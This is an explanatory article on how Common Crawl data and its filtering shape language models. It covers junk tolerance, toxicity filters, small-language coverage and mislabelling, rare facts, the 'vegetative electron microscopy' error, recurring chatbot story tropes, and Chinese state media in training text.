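where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of tokens in training (counting repeats) and M the number of parameters. They extended the trend in two ways, once with 600 training tokens per parameter and once with four passes through the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations.

In the first case, the formula implies a model with 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes through the pool. In the second, the model would need about 170 trillion parameters. The largest training run known in 2025 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, 2,000 times fewer than 10³⁰, and the largest run is forecast to reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

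The projection is the weakest part of the study. It extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, using lines fitted to one point per model size. Small samples also contain few duplicates, while the full archive contains many. Godey and colleagues started from an English dataset covering 99 snapshots, in which removing near-duplicates across all snapshots had cut the text by 80%. If most of the extra text is copies, the whole archive contains much less new information than the small samples suggest, and the crossover could come much later, though Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their conclusion.

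### Why large models tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues tested how bad the text could get by adding two kinds of junk. One was random strings of letters. The other was real web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. The smallest model did worse with either kind. The gap shrank for larger models, and at 330 million parameters all but one of the models trained with shuffled pages eventually beat the model trained without them. The exception had eight times as much junk as ordinary text and was still improving when training stopped.

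Shuffled pages contain some information. "Paris France the is of capital" still puts "Paris" near "France". A model has to use that information without learning that people write this way. A large model can do so because it learns to distinguish shuffled text from ordinary text. If the first few words are out of order, it predicts more disorder, and otherwise it predicts ordinary sentences. As a sign of this, the researchers found that the advantage from the extra pages disappeared at the very start of documents, before any words could show whether the page was shuffled.

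They also proved a version of this for a very simple model, a single matrix that turns inputs into outputs. The data come from several tasks whose inputs never overlap, so the model can always tell them apart. If the matrix has room for r independent patterns, its lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. Suppose there are three, with strengths 5, 3 and 1. A model with room for one leaves an error of 9 + 1 = 10, besides the noise. With room for two it leaves 1, and with room for three it leaves nothing. Junk then takes up space in a small model but costs a large one nothing. Language models are far more complicated than a single matrix, so the proof makes the explanation plausible without establishing it.

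### False text that looks like good text

The explanation assumes that the model can tell junk from ordinary text. Mohri and colleagues expect the explanation to fail for false statements that look exactly like reliable ones. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough in normal-looking articles will learn the wrong capital, however large the model is.

Their paper includes a formula for when a filter helps with this. Let P be the share of relevant pages that give the right answer. Let k be the fraction of wrong pages that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right pages that it keeps. After filtering, the share of right answers is

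P / (P + (1 − P) × k)

In the Australian example, 90% of pages name Canberra as the capital and 10% name Sydney. A filter that keeps right pages twice as often as wrong ones has k = 0.5 and raises the share naming Canberra to 95%. A filter with k = 1 leaves the share unchanged, and one with k = 2 lowers it to 82%. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores that a GPT-3-style filter gave to reliable and unreliable news outlets. For news, k is therefore probably close to 1, which would mean the filter throws away most of the text without making the rest more truthful.

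A strict filter can also remove every page on a subject. If three pages describe a village and each has a 1.6% chance of staying, there is a 95% chance that the filter will remove all three.

Mohri and colleagues think that convincing false text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had the language model GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the figures were 5.89 and zero. They call the study very brief. Its results are reassuring about textbook facts but of little use for judging text about elections or wars, where governments and campaigners have reasons to publish falsehoods.

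The experiments did not measure whether the models repeated falsehoods, produced insults or treated groups differently. The test text also limits what the experiments can show about gaps. If the unfiltered text made the models better at African American English, for example, the loss figures would barely change, because C4 and FineWeb-Edu contain so little of it.

### The price of removing toxic text

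For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on text with different ages, sources and filters. Removing toxic documents made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at standard tasks and at recognising toxic text. Quality filters improved performance on most tasks, even though they left less text to train on. They did not make toxic output less likely.

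The researchers concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. A company detecting abuse in a forum needs a model trained on some abusive text, while the maker of a children's story-writing app may accept a weaker model in return for cleaner text. Mohri and colleagues also cite work suggesting that some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct later. These models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the trade-off may differ for current ones.

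### Keeping more text and choosing it better

Strong evidence still supports curation for models of the size people train today. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Better filtering accounts for only part of the gain from data, because the newer datasets also benefited from broader crawls and better text extraction.

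Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far below Mohri and colleagues' projected crossover. The two studies are compatible, because Mohri and colleagues studied what works best when computing power is no longer the limit. They expect filtering to remain important as long as computing power is scarce.

The newest datasets are meant to be both large and clean. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers and adds 1.9 trillion tokens of AI-written text, for a total of 6.3 trillion. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, training on the full dataset matches DCLM's results on MMLU, and the dataset has four times as many unique tokens of real web text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports NVIDIA's comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, in which training on Nemotron-CC's high-quality part gave an average score of 60.1 across ten tests, compared with 57.0 for DCLM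 and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that rewriting helped, because a model learns a fact better when the training text states it in varied wording.

Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, goes further and uses a language model for both text extraction and filtering. Given a written description of useful training text, the model reads a page's raw HTML and either turns it into clean text or discards it. From the same Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Liang trained models with up to 2.9 billion parameters on the resulting data and measured bits per byte, the amount of information a model still needs to reconstruct each byte (roughly one character) of text. The new method lowered this by up to 12.9%.

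A large language model is too slow to run on the whole archive, so Liang trained a chain of three much smaller models to imitate it. The small models matched its keep-or-discard decisions in 94.6% of cases and lowered bits per byte further. The resulting dataset, Atlantic-CC, has 17.1 trillion tokens, 4.5 times as many as DCLM-Baseline. This method keeps far more text and still produces better models, which is strong evidence that DCLM's filter discarded a lot of useful material. The result does not support keeping everything, because the language model still rejects some pages.

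The team behind Marin, an open project for training language models, keeps some weaker text and adjusts how often it appears in training. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes low-quality documents as useful because much of what a model encounters in the world is messy. The team removed duplicates and leaked benchmark answers, then sorted the remaining text into 200 groups by topic and quality. It ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how much weight to give each group. Because the team used benchmark scores to guide these estimates, a topic that no benchmark covers has little chance of getting more weight.

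## Languages and facts with few pages in the archive

Common Crawl has so few pages in many languages and on many subjects that any filter has little to choose from. English, by contrast, makes up about two fifths of every snapshot. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English made up 40.58% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot. In late 2025, English had 42.1% and Russian, the next most common language, had 6.5%.

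### Pages per speaker

According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Chinese has 14.3% of the world's speakers but 5.6% of the pages, and Arabic has 4.1% of the speakers but 0.7% of the pages. Russian's share of pages is about twice its share of speakers, and German's is more than three times its share of speakers.

The differences are much larger among smaller languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives the number of speakers of 30 languages and each language's share of pages in a March 2026 snapshot. The last column below converts some of these figures into pages per speaker, assuming the snapshot has 2.1 billion pages.

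| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 2,160 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% | 1,070 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 570 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 170 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 120 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 37 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 6 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 5 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 3 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001% | 2 |

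Icelandic has about 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine internet is mostly in English, so Tagalog speakers may write a lot online without adding to the Tagalog total.

Persian has only 0.70% of the pages, but that is roughly 15 million pages in a single snapshot, compared with about 2,000 for Fijian. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that a language like Persian can't be called short of digital text.

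All these shares depend on a program called CLD2, which guesses the main language of each page. Common Crawl says CLD2 can identify 160 languages, out of the roughly 7,000 that people speak. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) lists Sardinian, Walloon and Cornish among the languages it cannot recognise. Pages in these languages may be in the archive, but the statistics count them as something else. Burkert and colleagues think the program also undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Tigrinya.

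Common Crawl has asked volunteers to suggest websites in languages other than English. Vaughan reports that, in the project's first year, 67 people helped add more than 4,700 addresses to the list the crawler starts from. This number is tiny compared with two billion pages, but a few dozen new sites could noticeably increase the text available in a language like Fijian.

### Pages assigned to the wrong language

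Even a very accurate language detector can fill the dataset of a language that has few web pages with pages in other languages. Suppose a snapshot contains 2,000 Fijian pages and 860 million English ones, and the detector recognises every Fijian page but mistakes one English page in 100,000 for Fijian. It will label 8,600 English pages as Fijian, so 81% of the "Fijian" dataset will be English. The English dataset will lose only 0.001% of its pages.

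In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) examined 205 single-language collections from five public datasets, three of them made from Common Crawl (CCAligned, OSCAR and mC4, the multilingual version of C4). Volunteers read about 100 lines from each collection and marked whether each line was acceptable text in the right language. For datasets of translations, they also checked whether the paired texts matched. In 87 of the collections, less than half of the sample was usable, including 15 where none of it was.

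In mC4, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. The language detector had not been built to recognise Kinyarwanda or Twi, so it labelled their text as languages it rated as similar. The mislabelling harms both Shona and Kinyarwanda, for example, because a model learns incorrect Shona and the Kinyarwanda text is not available as Kinyarwanda.

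Dataset builders could easily overlook these problems, as two ways of averaging the results show.

| Dataset | Correct lines, every language counted equally | Correct lines, languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |

A random line from mC4 has a 63% chance of coming from one of its eight largest languages, and the text in all eight was nearly perfect. A dataset builder who checks random lines will therefore mostly see good text.

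The percentages are rough because only one person rated each line, often without speaking the language, and the researchers deliberately included the smallest collections. But they told the volunteers to be lenient, so the true quality may have been lower.

The errors probably affected models too. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their ratings with how well a model trained on CCAligned and similar data translated into English. Translation quality correlated with the share of correct lines at 0.44 and with the amount of data at 0.66. It correlated at 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences.

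Using a better detector to delete lines in the wrong language can leave a small language with too little text. When the researchers tried this on CCAligned, the share of Lingala text that was really Lingala rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter also removed half of the correct sentences. That left only about 3,000, probably too few to build a useful model. Work on detection continues, and in February 2026 Common Crawl and its partners released *CommonLID*, a test of how well detectors recognise 109 languages in real web text.

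### Machine-translated pages

A page in the right language can still be a poor example of it if a machine translated it. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) searched for such text in sentences from 32 Common Crawl snapshots collected between 2017 and 2020. They started with a dataset of matching sentences in pairs of languages and joined the pairs into larger groups. For example, if an English sentence matched one in Spanish and another in Portuguese, all three went into one group. The groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

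Sentences found in only two languages averaged 74.5 on an automated estimate of translation quality, while those found in eight or more averaged 68.3. The researchers concluded that machines had produced most translations of sentences found in many languages, since few people would pay human translators to put the same text into eight languages and get poor results.

In Thompson and colleagues' dataset, the average sentence in the ten languages with the least data appeared in 8.6 languages, counting its translations, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most. A large fraction of sentences in the smaller languages also had a translation in the dataset. They therefore inferred that machines had written much of the web in those languages.

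That inference is plausible but indirect. The researchers scored translations only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and they could compare translated sentences with the total number of sentences for only 54 of the 90 languages. The method also relies on software that is biased toward machine translations when it matches sentences. The study's figure of 57.1% is the share of translated sentences that appeared in at least three languages, so it does not directly measure a share of the whole web. The study also cannot show the current situation, because its newest pages date from February 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

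The choice of what to translate adds a second bias. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences found in two languages but 40.1% of those found in eight or more. When the researchers looked up 100 of these sentences online, most came from shallow articles, such as tips for new boat owners, apparently written in English to earn advertising money. A model that learns a small language from such pages learns awkward grammar and very little about the lives of the language's speakers.

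### Filters adjusted to each language

For years, builders of multilingual datasets applied nearly the same rules to every language. mC4, for example, dropped pages with fewer than three lines of at least 200 characters. In Thompson and colleagues' data, sentences found in only two languages averaged 104 characters in English and 28 in Chinese. A 200-character line therefore holds about two English sentences or seven Chinese ones, so the rule was much stricter for Chinese.

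*FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb, automatically adjusts its filters to each language's statistics. It covers more than 1,000 languages and draws on almost 100 snapshots. Its builders also published the text from before the final filtering, so speakers of a language can apply better rules of their own.

Better filters can remove misidentified and machine-translated pages but cannot add missing ones. When a language has few pages, one type of publisher can easily supply a large share of them. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

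### How well models handle small languages

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models by having them translate English texts into 29 other languages and back again. Three AI judges from different companies then compared the results with the originals. A language's average translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, so a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% of pages goes with about as much improvement as a rise from 1% to 10%. If the extra pages cause the improvement, adding the same number of pages would help small languages far more than large ones.

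The correlation alone cannot prove that. Languages with many pages also tend to have more books, more dictionaries and more attention from AI companies, and some are closer to English. The leading companies also don't publish how much text they use in each language, so the Common Crawl share is only a stand-in for that amount. Burkert and colleagues also found that the gap between large and small languages has narrowed with successive model releases.

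The models were much worse at spotting grammatical mistakes. Linguists wrote 100 difficult sentences for each language, half of them with an error. One Finnish example used "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" when the correct form is "Thaimaahan". The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. A model that was right about 68% of the time on both kinds of sentence would get that score. The linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five other models had misjudged, so ordinary text would be easier. Most of the models' errors came from accepting incorrect sentences. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models treat common mistakes as normal because their training text contains them.

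Models can also shift a small language towards the standard form of larger, closely related ones. Das (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Interference*, found this with Kamtapuri, a language of North Bengal, and attributes it to a "strong alignment bias toward high-resource standards" rather than missing knowledge. If so, adding a few Kamtapuri pages to the training text may not be enough to correct it.

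Thin coverage also affects how models describe people. *TALES* (2025) examined stories that models wrote about Indian cultures. The models misrepresented the cultures more often when writing in Indian languages with less data and when the characters came from lesser-known regions.

### Stereotypes learned from Indonesian web pages

A small language's web pages can also carry local stereotypes that English tests miss. Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *IndoBias*, wrote 544 pairs of Indonesian sentences that differ only in a word or phrase. One sentence in each pair matches a stereotype that Indonesians recognise, and the other contradicts it. For example, a pair might call Sundanese people friendly in one version and cold in the other. The bias score is

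S = pairs in which the stereotype has the lower perplexity / all pairs

A model that prefers the stereotype half the time scores 0.5, and one that always prefers it scores 1.

Researchers trained the same small model, IndoBERT, from scratch on three collections of Indonesian text to see how the source of the text affects the model.

| Training text | Bias score |
|---|---|
| CC-100, made from Common Crawl | 0.585 |
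| Wikipedia | 0.555 |
| News articles from the site Liputan6 | 0.546 |

The differences are small. If each score covers all 544 pairs, the Common Crawl model chose the stereotype about 318 times, the Wikipedia model 302 times and the news model 297 times. Treating the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference between the first two scores is

√(0.585 × 0.415 / 544 + 0.555 × 0.445 / 544) ≈ 0.030

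This is as large as the difference, so chance could easily explain it. The real uncertainty may be somewhat smaller because both models saw the same sentences. But the researchers report only one training run for each collection, and another run could give a different result.

Even if the difference is real, it could have several causes. Hanif and colleagues blame the unfiltered nature of Common Crawl text, but CC-100 had been filtered to keep pages that resembled Wikipedia. The collections also differ in size. Each model trained on about 16 billion tokens, far more than Indonesian Wikipedia contains, so the Wikipedia model must have trained on the same articles many times. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Common Crawl makes models more biased than edited text does.

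The study's tests of existing models show how a model's poor knowledge of a language can hide its bias. Sailor2-8B-Chat, a model made for Southeast Asian languages, preferred the stereotype in 79.6% of the Indonesian pairs about identity but only 61.3% of the same pairs in Javanese. The lower score may reflect weaker knowledge of Javanese rather than less bias, because a model that understood no Javanese would choose at random and score about 50%, which counts as perfectly unbiased. Models also seem to pick up a language's stereotypes as they learn the language better. When developers gave three models further training on regional languages, the models' preference for stereotypes rose, by an average of 6.1 percentage points for Sailor2-8B.

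Sentence pairs also leave out groups too little known to have a common stereotype. Hanif and colleagues therefore ran a second test covering 336 ethnic groups, religions, institutions and other categories, in which models had to choose between a positive and a negative label. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, linked the Korowai, a small group in Papua, with worse living conditions than the much larger Javanese and Sundanese groups. The link may partly reflect real poverty, but a model that applies it to every Korowai person would still be unfair.

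### Facts that few pages mention

Even in English, many facts appear on only a few pages. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how this affects models' answers. They used software to identify the people, places and things named in several large training datasets. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

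A document can mention a question's subject and its answer without stating the fact that links them, so the counts are approximate. Well-documented facts might also be easier for models to get right for other reasons. To test this, the researchers removed from C4 the documents relevant to a sample of questions and trained a new model on the rest. It did worse on those questions than a model trained on all of C4, especially on those that originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the documents themselves make a difference.

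Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about such facts well without outside text. Supplying relevant text with each question was far more effective, and it made accuracy depend less on what was in the training data.

Later results from OpenAI support this. Its SimpleQA test, released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be hard for models. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly from memory, and GPT-4.5, a much larger model released in early 2025, answered 62.5%. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web answered 90%, so on this test search made up most of GPT-4o's shortfall and helped more than using a larger model.

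These questions suit a search engine, however, because their writers had to give a web page supporting each answer, and searching cannot help with a fact that no page states. The test also does not count how many pages mention each fact, so it cannot show how much searching helped with the rarest facts.

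## A nonsense scientific term that language models repeat

When only a few pages mention something, there is little correct text to outweigh a mistake on those pages. The best-known example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a scientific method that does not exist. Scanning electron microscopy is a real method that forms an image of a surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. In biology, "vegetative" describes a cell that is growing rather than dormant as a spore. The combination makes no sense, but about two dozen published papers contain it, and several well-known language models have produced it.

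### Two accidents and two dozen papers

In 2022 a Russian chemist who looks for fraud in scientific papers noticed the phrase in an article about wastewater. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the chemist told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer with the same hobby, who found it in several other papers. Magazinov also pointed to a possible source, a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that converted the scanned page to text would have joined the words if it read straight across both columns.

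Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also describe a second accident involving two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, that used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a typing or translation slip could easily turn one into the other.

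The slip alone could explain the two Iranian papers. Both came out before GPT-3, the earliest model known to produce the phrase. Commenters on Language Hat's blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* noticed that many of the papers containing the nonsense phrase print the abbreviation SEM, for scanning electron microscopy, right beside it. The publisher MDPI later corrected one paper to read "scanning electron microscopy", which also suggests that this was the intended term.

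It is less clear why the phrase became more common in the 2020s. Magazinov suspected that a language model had learned it from the 1959 article and that a network of fraudsters had then plagiarised the model's text. The wastewater paper does look like the work of a paper mill, a business that sells fake research, because it matched an advertisement on the messaging app Telegram for places on a paper's list of authors. But the chemist commented on the paper in November 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that month. If the paper's writers used a language model, it was an earlier and less widely used one. They could also have made the same translation error or copied an older paper.

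The publishers responded differently. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing problems with peer review and references as well as "nonstandard phrases". Elsevier at first defended a different paper. The journal's editor-in-chief said the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the material was cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. The paper was a literature review, and a Language Hat commenter pointed out that the study it was reviewing had used scanning electron microscopy. Elsevier eventually issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. An automated tool that checks 130 million articles every week now flags the phrase as a warning sign.

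### How the researchers tested language models

Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the 1950s articles and checked whether the models continued them with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model from 2018, did not. The researchers published a list of GPT-3.5's most likely continuations. The top 17 all contained "vegetative electron microscopy" and were 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error.

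The researchers then compared what was known about each model's training text. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, and BERT on Wikipedia and books. GPT-3 was trained on similar sources too, but most of its text came from Common Crawl, so the researchers named it as the most likely source of the term. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* points out that they could do this only because OpenAI named the dataset in its GPT-3 paper.

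The test is good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase from its training text, because a model is unlikely to invent the same nonsense term that already existed in a badly scanned article. It is weaker evidence that the phrase came from Common Crawl. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and a larger model can retain rarer passages. It also trained on newer pages linked from Reddit and on two collections of books that OpenAI has barely described, and any of these sources could have included the phrase. To rule out these other explanations, someone would have to train a second GPT-3 without the Common Crawl pages.

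Even if the phrase came from Common Crawl, it could have been on several kinds of page. OpenAI used snapshots from 2016 to 2019, which could include the abstracts of the Iranian papers as well as the scanned 1950s articles. The abstracts may have been more likely to be included than the scans, because the crawler rarely saves PDFs. But the researchers took their prompts from the 1950s articles, and a model trained on the Iranian abstracts but not the articles would have been less likely to produce the phrase at exactly that point in the text.

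Searching the training text would give more direct evidence, but OpenAI has never published GPT-3's filtered pages, and Snoswell and colleagues don't report searching the archive itself. Other researchers have since built searchable indexes of DCLM-Baseline and a few snapshots from 2025. Finding the phrase there would show that newer models could have learned it from Common Crawl, but not that GPT-3 did. *Incident 1044* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, rightly describes the contamination as "purported".

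No published test appears to cover the models of 2026, so it is unknown whether they still produce the phrase. The newest models that Snoswell and colleagues tested date from 2024. A new test would be harder to interpret because the web now contains many articles about the mistake. Training on those articles could lead a current model either to complete the old passage with the phrase or to avoid it.

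### Why a rare error can last

An invented example shows how a model can learn a phrase that hardly anyone uses. Suppose the training text contains "scanning electron microscopy" 100,000 times and "vegetative electron microscopy" 20 times. A model that matched these proportions would choose "vegetative" over "scanning" about once in 5,000 cases. But suppose five of the 20 are in copies of the misread article, and the training text contains no correct copy. The nonsense phrase then follows the words that lead up to it in all five copies, so the best prediction after those words gives it a probability of 100%. Adding five correct copies of the article would lower that to 50%.

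Snoswell and colleagues' prompts resemble the second situation. They are a good way to find out whether a model has learned the phrase, but they don't measure how often it would appear when a student asks a chatbot about microscopes. It would probably appear very rarely, because the correct term is so common.

Deduplication would not solve the problem, because it could reduce the five misread copies to one but there would still be no correct copy. Quality classifiers like those used for GPT-3 and DCLM-Baseline would not help either. "Vegetative", "electron" and "microscopy" are ordinary scientific words, so a journal abstract with this mistake would get nearly the same score as one without it.

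A dataset builder who knows about the phrase can delete every page that contains it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete articles explaining the mistake, including their own, much as C4's word list deleted harmless pages about sex. Such a rule also works only for errors that someone has noticed. Language models may copy the phrase into new text, which later models then train on. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that errors of this kind will cause "more and more problems" as datasets include more AI-written text. The microscope error was an accident, but someone could also plant a false claim on purpose, and few pages would contradict it if little else had been written on the subject.

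### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Popular misconceptions get into models for the opposite reason, because many pages repeat them. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common false belief, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same type, although larger models do better with rare facts. Both results make sense if a larger model is better at learning what its training text contains, true or false.

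The 58% partly reflects the choice of questions, because the researchers tried many of them on GPT-3 and dropped those it usually got right. The test supports the idea that models imitate human mistakes, but the researchers did not trace the wrong answers to particular pages.

TruthfulQA now has mostly historical value. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model scored only slightly higher on it than GPT-3.5, while post-training improved the score considerably. The questions and answers have been online since 2021, and quality classifiers tend to favour pages with leaked test questions. A high score in 2026 may therefore mean that a model has seen the answers, and it is weak evidence about misconceptions that the test does not include.

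*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the way developers train models would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. For example, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, three popular models all gave the wrong title and year. They probably made up their answers rather than repeated them from their training text.

### The lighthouse keeper in chatbot stories

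Shared web data is a plausible cause when models from different companies make the same odd mistake, but *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) describes a shared habit that ordinary web text cannot easily explain. Hamilton and Mimno gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five simple story requests, such as "Tell me a story", and repeated each request 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, and the name Elias in 26.5%. The other words were the names Mara and Elara and occupations such as clockmaker and librarian.

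Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source by comparing the stories with 2,700 recent English novels and with Olmo 3's public training text, which includes Common Crawl. The figures below are uses per million words.

| Word | Chatbot stories | Novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining text | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
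| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| Clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The researchers chose the 11 words because the chatbots used them so often, so any comparison would make them look overused. That could hardly explain a difference as large as the one for "Elias", which was 900 times as common in chatbot stories as in novels. The classifier the researchers used to find web fiction also made some mistakes, but the words were rare in the rest of the pretraining text too.

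The post-training data is a better candidate, but it does not provide a simple explanation either. Only about 4% of its 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. Most of the stories came from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of these contained one. The share was 8.0% in preference data, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and 10.9% in reinforcement learning data, which is used to train a model by rewarding its own attempts. Both shares are still far below 88.3%.

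Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training gives a small group of stories an outsized influence. Many other stories feature copyrighted characters or adult content. If developers train a model to avoid both, harmless tales about lighthouse keepers may be one of the few kinds left. Hamilton and Mimno did not test this, and they could inspect the training data of only one of the four models. The models also differ more than the combined figure suggests. Gemini used "Elias" more than 1,000 times as often as Claude, and "Mara" came mostly from OpenAI's model, although the lighthouse was common in all four models' stories.

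A flaw that many models share therefore does not prove that they inherited it from Common Crawl. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both produced "vegetative electron microscopy". They may have learned it from a common source on the web, but they could also have learned it from licensed journals or from text that other models wrote. The case is stronger for GPT-3, because the phrase was in print before OpenAI trained the model and a large part of the training text came from Common Crawl.

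The lighthouse stories are now spreading onto the web. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) found the character in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites. Daniel May, a software engineer, saw in Google's search statistics that people did not look up the name until late 2025. New snapshots of Common Crawl will probably contain some of these stories, and models trained on those snapshots may learn about Elias from the web. Someone who searches only the newest snapshots could then wrongly conclude that chatbots originally got the character from the web.

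## Chinese state media in training data and in chatbot answers

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" got onto the web by accident and appears in only about two dozen papers. By contrast, a government that controls its country's newspapers can put the same sentences on thousands of pages in a day and stop people from publishing pages that contradict them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that this control already affects chatbots' answers, although the governments were probably trying to influence readers, not AI.

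Nature published their article in May 2026. It consists of six studies, five about China. The researchers call news text that a government scripts or curates "state-coordinated media". They avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to attack media they disagree with. Their Chinese examples come from two collections. One has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that, according to the researchers' earlier work, follow scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these articles. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

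### Official wording in a cleaned dataset

The researchers first searched for this text in CulturaX, an open dataset in 167 languages. Its builders combined mC4 with four releases of OSCAR, all made from Common Crawl, then cleaned and deduplicated the result. The Chinese part has 189.5 million documents.

Software split each document into overlapping runs of five words and compared them with the runs in the state articles. If no run occurs twice in the same text, the measure of similarity is

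shared runs / √(runs in the document × runs in the article)

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. A web page with 1,000 runs and an article with 250 would have to share 100 runs to reach that score. Two research assistants checked a sample to see whether the overlaps could be coincidence. Among the weakest matches, with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 85.6% involved copying and the other 94.8%.

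The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the same rate. The rate was between 3.3% and 24% for documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and highest for those that mention meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. According to the researchers' companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, mC4 had the highest rate of the five source datasets, at 2.1%.

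Waight and colleagues found that CulturaX contains about 12 times as many pages sharing wording with Chinese state media articles as pages sharing wording with Chinese Wikipedia. People often quote a ratio of 41, but that comparison is less fair because it counts state media wording on any site and Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site.

Most of the matched documents are not reprints. Many are web pages that combine several pieces of content, only some of which overlap with a state article. Others use standard official phrases about a different event. A page can also match because it quotes an official statement to criticise it. The search therefore shows that official wording is common in the dataset, especially on political subjects, but a matched page does not necessarily support the government.

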